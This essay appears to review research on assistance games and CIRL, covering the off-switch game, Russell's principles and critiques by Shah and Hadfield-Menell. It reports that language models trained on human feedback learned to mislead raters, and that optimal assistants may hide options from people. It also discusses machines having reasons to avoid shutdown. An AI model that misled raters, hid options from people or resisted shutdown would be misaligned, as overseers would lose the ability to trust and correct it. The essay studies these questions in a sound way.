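The game also gives a way to judge clarifying questions. Suppose a user asks a language model to summarise a contract and might want either the costs or the risks. The right summary is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the model guesses, it is right 60% of the time, so guessing is worth 6 on average. If it asks, it always writes the right summary, but the question reduces the value to her by 1, so asking is worth 9. A rater who sees only the model's first reply may prefer the guess, because a question contains no summary. Training on single replies would then teach the model to guess. If raters judged the whole conversation, they would favour the question. Because this difference comes from when raters give feedback, a better reward model fitted to single replies wouldn't remove it.

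Some researchers are also applying assistance without reward inference to language models. Shallow Review's overview of the field, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, lists *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* among recent work. That paper shares several authors with *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. An assistant that only tries to increase a person's influence has no estimate of θ, but one can still use the game to analyse how well it serves people who want different things.

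### Prediction and redescription

CHAI (2020), Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reported a formal demonstration that many settings studied by other safety groups fit within the assistance-game framework. This proves little by itself, because the framework is so general. As Emmons and colleagues note, the partially observable game is computationally equivalent to a two-player decentralised POMDP, so it can represent almost any problem in which two parties share a reward. Researchers were using inverse reinforcement learning long before 2016, and describing it as one side of a game doesn't change the reward function the algorithm infers.

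Describing reward learning as a game is more useful when it leads people to ask a question they weren't already asking. Once writing a reward function counts as an action, it is natural to ask what else the designer could have written and what information she had when she wrote it. Inverse reward design follows from the answer. Similarly, treating an expert demonstration as one policy among many led to the result that demonstrating expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach.

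The analysis of hidden errors comes closest to a successful prediction. Lang and colleagues released their proof in February 2024. Later that year, in experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, language models optimised for human feedback learned to mislead people. Anyone who thought raters could be fooled might have expected this without a theorem, but the theory adds a testable prediction that the incentive to mislead should shrink as raters see more of what the model did. In their work on observation interference, Emmons and colleagues make a similar claim about assistants that can explain themselves, but their results come from small examples and a simulation, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

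The game is little help in judging how hard a channel of communication is to use. In the BASALT competition, which Shah described on the podcast TalkRL in 2022, entrants were given tasks in Minecraft, such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it, and could convey them to an agent however they liked. They could, for example, write a reward function, give demonstrations or corrections, or compare videos. The winning team combined a navigation policy learned from demonstrations with a lot of hand engineering, and a team that used a more general learning method came close behind. A theory of what each kind of feedback reveals about θ would not have predicted how much the hand engineering helped.

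The single human in the game also stands for several groups of people in RLHF. Raters supply the evidence, developers write the instructions that raters follow, and users use the resulting model. If raters prefer long answers and a user wants a short one, the model can learn the raters' θ perfectly and still serve that user badly. The game could include more players, but somebody would then have to decide whose reward the assistant should maximise when they disagree.

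## What its authors and critics say the framework is for

The researchers who introduced assistance games have described the games' purpose in different ways, sometimes within a single paper. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed CIRL as a "formal definition of the value alignment problem", the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people value. They also meant it to help design robots and analyse both players' incentives.

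The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure they really want the purpose they put into a machine. In the last sentence of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answered that it would be best to put in no specific purpose at all, and to design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". They presented this as a belief, and none of their three theorems is about convergence. In the paperclip game, an optimal robot learns only enough about how much the human likes paperclips to choose among its three actions, and never finds out the exact amount.

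In the abstract of *The Off-Switch Game* (November 2016, revised June 2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that building an "appropriate level of uncertainty" about objectives into machines "leads to safer designs". They are more cautious in the conclusion, where they call such machines "a promising area for research". The level of uncertainty matters because, they warn, an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

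That paper was also partly an attempt to convince AI researchers, with simple mathematics, that a machine with a task would have a reason to avoid being switched off, Hadfield-Menell said in June 2021 on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI risk. Russell had been giving talks to researchers and kept meeting people who didn't see why. Hadfield-Menell said the attempt had "not really" worked, because the people they were arguing with had moved on to other concerns, but he thought papers like it had arguably made the subject less of a taboo.

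### Russell's case for building such machines

Russell presented the design reading to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) lists his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the game, these correspond to the shared reward, the hidden θ and the human model. According to the article, Russell contends that uncertainty about preferences, and the need to look to people for guidance, will keep AI systems safe.

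This claim is much stronger than the theorems support, because it omits their conditions on the prior and the human model. One critic complained in a forum discussion that Russell sounds far more confident than his progress justifies. Rohin Shah replied that Russell was writing for the wider world, where people don't put "probably" in every sentence, and that the book openly describes unsolved problems. One is that people are nearly always in the middle of some larger plan, so a machine shouldn't conclude that someone writing a summary has compared it with becoming a firefighter and preferred the summary. People's preferences may also change, and the self that lives through an experience may want something different from the self that remembers it. Russell thinks solving these problems will take psychology and neuroscience as well as AI.

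In 2022 Russell was still defending the off-switch argument in his exchange with Yudkowsky. In February 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning that the race between technology companies could risk human extinction. Someone could share that worry and still doubt that assistance games are the remedy.

### Hadfield-Menell's account in 2021

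On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said that building current AI systems as solutions to such a game would not, on its own, meaningfully reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. A system powerful enough to be dangerous would have to keep track of its uncertainty about human goals, which he thought was beyond the inference methods available in 2021. He thought researchers could use the theory to see what to aim for and what is likely to fail, but that it "doesn't directly give us a recipe".

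He favoured the framework as an agent design for some everyday products, but not as a way to make a very powerful AI safe. A company like Facebook can measure how much people use its site but not how much they regret it, so its software optimises for use. An assistance game could let the company aim at richer goals, and would treat continuing oversight as part of the problem from the start.

The choice of prior shows how the two uses differ. For a product with many users, Hadfield-Menell would fit the prior to data about them, and a wrong prior would be a defect in the product. For a worst-case analysis, he would take as broad a set of reward functions as possible and look for systems that do well against all of them. Such an analysis can avoid relying on a prior.

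He would also use optimal pairs to find the limits of any design. If even the best pair leaves the robot ignorant of part of what the person wants, a smarter robot won't help, and the person needs more chances to communicate before the robot acts.

Filan pointed out a tension between this account and *The Off-Switch Game*, which considers a designer who deliberately makes a robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell answered that the paper modelled a designer who doesn't know how rational the user will be, and that the section looked ahead to later work on obedience by him and his colleagues. This resolves only part of the tension. One can study a designer's choices without recommending any, but the abstract of *The Off-Switch Game* does make a recommendation.

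Filan was nervous about a machine that calculates whether an order to shut down is informative enough to follow, and preferred one that simply obeys. Hadfield-Menell said the right choice depends on how well the designers have identified the features that matter. He was comfortable with a self-driving car that makes this calculation. Where designers are much less sure they have identified those features, he wanted the system to defer in general, at least for a long initial period. He also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational agents in the limit, and expected managing goals to matter in AI as much as achieving them.

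His advice to people who work with deep learning doesn't require a Bayesian agent. They should treat labels and rewards as attempts to describe what they want, and ask whether those descriptions contain enough information. When a system does something they dislike that no measurement captures, they should develop one and use it to improve the system.

### A problem statement or a solution

In 2022, Paul Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky or Richard Ngo might object to CIRL as "a problem restatement". On this view, CIRL could help explain the alignment problem to AI researchers without talk of killer robots, but it should then be compared with other statements of the problem, not with solutions. Christiano suspected that they didn't know how Hadfield-Menell thinks about CIRL. Ivan Vendrov replied that he agreed CIRL is "a problem formalization rather than a solution approach", and that having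 a precise mathematical object to point to had been very helpful in his conversations with AI researchers.

Other supporters have said similar things. A forum commenter was excited about CIRL because it gives a precise definition of assistance for sequences of decisions, and thought that most people at CHAI, Russell's research centre, held a similar view. The commenter saw the algorithm and the results about teaching as examples of what one can do with the formalism, and said they don't address the core of AI alignment. An answer to the forum question *Is CIRL a promising agenda* calls CIRL "a first step", although its writer likes the approach.

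Commentators disagree about how valuable CIRL is as a problem statement. One critic argued that 99% of the difficulty lies in the rule for updating beliefs about what people value, and that CIRL puts this difficulty into one small component, which researchers then ignore. Shah compared CIRL to the rocket equation, saying that someone who wants to reach the Moon should be excited to discover it even though 99% of the work still lies ahead. Another critic replied that the rocket equation accounts for far more than 5% of the conceptual work of reaching the Moon, while CIRL accounts for less than 5% of the conceptual work of alignment, and probably less than 1%.

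Nobody can measure these percentages, but the comparison does show a real difference. By the rocket equation, a rocket that has to gain three times its exhaust speed must start out about 20 times as heavy as it ends. An engineer can measure the exhaust speed on a test stand and work out how much fuel to carry. An assistance game also yields exact answers, but only after someone has supplied the prior and the human model, and nobody has a comparable way to measure those.

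### Shah's "math poetry"

Shah once held a view close to the design reading. He told Filan in December 2020 that when he joined CHAI, he expected a superintelligent system to look like an expected utility maximiser. He thought its utility function would determine everything else about it, so the task was to supply the right one, and inverse reinforcement learning seemed a natural way to do that. By the time of the interview, he no longer accepted this argument.

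Around 2022, Shah called assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He compared them to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Shah called that idea English poetry. Both ideas describe something good, but neither includes a method for building it, which requires knowing where the machine's abilities come from.

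Like problem definitions in general, the framework doesn't provide a method for solving the problem it defines. A programmer can't learn how to write a good chess program from the rules of chess, though the rules do make it clear when a program has won. Stating the problem as a game also allows calculations that an English description doesn't. Researchers can solve small cases and find unexpected behavior, as they did when optimal assistants turned out to hide options from people.

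Shah thought most of the reasons people give for doubting CIRL are bad. In his view, an assistant with exactly the right reward space and human model would do many of the things people want from a corrigible agent. He called CIRL poetry because nobody knows how to get the reward space and human model right.

### Beliefs about very many goals

Shah doesn't work on algorithms for assistance games because they need explicit probabilities over very large reward spaces. He thought no great techniques for this existed, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would probably arrive before they did. Hadfield-Menell had given much the same reason in 2021 for not expecting direct implementations to reduce existential risk. *Is CIRL a promising agenda* adds that inference becomes impractical as the environment gets larger and the interaction longer.

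AssistanceZero appeared after these statements and answers part of the objection, since it handled more than 10^400 possible buildings. The number of goals is therefore no obstacle by itself. What matters more is how the parts of a goal depend on each other. Suppose the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions determine what someone wants from a holiday. If the answers are independent, an assistant needs only 30 probabilities. If any answer can depend on any combination of the others, it needs

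$$2^{30} - 1 \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

A neural network can learn which dependencies matter, but only from many examples of complete goals. A general assistant has no dataset comparable to AssistanceZero's dataset of houses.

### Narrow safety margins

Shah also worried that assistance games might have narrow safety margins. If the assistant's model of the human is slightly wrong, it may learn a slightly wrong reward function, and a powerful assistant that maximises that function could still cause a catastrophe.

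How serious this is depends on how the parts of what people value fit together. Suppose there are 100 parts, and the assistant gets each one right with probability 99%, independently of the others. If the parts simply add up, people can expect 99% of the possible value. If one wrong part ruins everything, as one wrong ingredient ruins the meal in the kitchen game, the probability of a good outcome is

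$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To raise this to 99%, the assistant would have to cut its error rate on each part by a factor of 100, to 0.01%.

Shah didn't think this was enough to rule out the approach. If narrow margins were the only problem, he would still want a large part of the field to work on assistance games, while others looked for approaches with wider margins.

Shah suggested using an AI's own abilities to develop a good human model while people can still turn it off. Someone else asked Vendrov why anyone would put a prior into a superintelligent agent when they could first update the prior on evidence about people and inspect the resulting preferences. This approach gives up some of the benefits of learning while acting, but it lets people catch mistakes before the agent acts. They would more easily spot a wrong preference than a missing one, because a missing preference would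 not appear among those they inspect.

The objection doesn't favour fixed objectives either, because a hand-written reward function has the same 100 parts to get right, and an agent that takes it as certain has no reason to ask about any of them.

### What deep learning leaves to chance

Shah's main reason for not working on assistance games was that he expected AGI to come from deep learning. He would have been excited about them if he had expected it to come from explicit planning or search. In that kind of system, programmers could write the part that holds beliefs about θ. According to a comment under *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, this would be a simple code change in which a distribution over reward functions replaces a known reward function.

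In deep learning, training searches for a program that performs well, and the intelligent part is the program it finds. The off-switch argument applies only if that program is uncertain about what people want and reduces its uncertainty by watching them. But designers only constrain what the program does on the training inputs. Suppose an assistant can meet 20 kinds of situation and in each can either go ahead or ask. If training covers 15 of them and fully determines the assistant's behaviour in those, it could still behave in 2⁵ = 32 different ways in the other five. One of these is what an uncertain Bayesian assistant would do. Another is to go ahead in all five, because the assistant has learned to ask only when a situation resembles one where asking was rewarded. Training makes some of the 32 more likely than others, but designers can't pick one by writing down an assistance game.

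AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the human's goal, and a search uses this prediction to choose actions. Once trained, however, the assistant does just as well without the search. It then takes its actions from another output of the same network, which isn't guaranteed to depend on the predicted goal in the way the theory requires.

Many other designs share this difficulty. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown, or one that puts safety strictly before its task, also has to reason in a particular way, which training doesn't guarantee. Shah said that anyone who tries to solve this problem ends up rediscovering what other alignment researchers already work on. Carey's shutdown module partly avoids the difficulty, because programmers can write the module by hand.

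One forum post claims that Russell's agenda is "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", and cites Shah and another researcher, Alex Turner. A reader who followed the link to Turner found criticism of the programme but no claim that it was irrelevant. Shah's argument doesn't go that far either, because it undermines predictions about how a trained network will reason but not conclusions about what its training rewards. If developers score a network by a simulated person's hidden goal instead of her approval, the network gains nothing in training by fooling her, however it reasons. Shallow Review describes the agenda partly as building environments that give AIs a better incentive to learn what people want. Its overview dates from 2025 or later, since it lists AssistanceZero among the results.

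### The best case for the design reading

A defender of the design reading can argue that an AI is safer if it is uncertain about its objective than if it is certain, even if uncertainty isn't enough to make it safe. Suppose developers give a powerful AI a seriously wrong objective 10% of the time, and outside safeguards fail one time in ten, independently of everything else. If the AI treats its objective as certain, people have to rely on those safeguards every time the objective is wrong, and the chance of disaster is 1%. If the AI is uncertain, and in half of those cases the true objective is among those it considers possible, it accepts correction in that half and the chance of disaster falls to 0.5%.

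Vendrov adds that even imperfect value learning would let people safely deploy more capable AIs, and that it might be decisive if those AIs then helped with alignment research. Shah thought there was about a 50% chance that a serious attempt at the approach would end with people concluding that full updating dooms it. He said that with those odds, people should obviously try if there were no other objections.

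The weak point in this argument is the word "half". A defender would have to show that an uncertain assistant accepts correction in a good share of the cases where its designers have made a serious mistake, including mistakes they didn't think of. So far the evidence comes mostly from tests in which the true goal was of a kind the assistant had trained on. A harder test would be to train a building assistant on houses, have people build mazes or sculptures with it, and see whether it stops when they tell it to. For comparison, the same people could use an assistant trained only to imitate expert help.

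She would also have to show that a trained network defers for the reason the theory gives. In the garage example, if the owner errs 10% of the time, the robot should wait for the owner's decision when 20% of such jobs are harmful and act without it when only 2% are. Researchers could train one network on many garages with different rates of harm, let it observe the rate in a new garage, and check whether it switches from waiting to acting near the predicted rate. They could then test it with owners who make kinds of mistakes that were not in its training, and measure how quickly the results get worse. If a small change in the owner's behaviour caused a large loss, Shah's worry about narrow margins would apply to trained networks as well as to exact solutions of the game.
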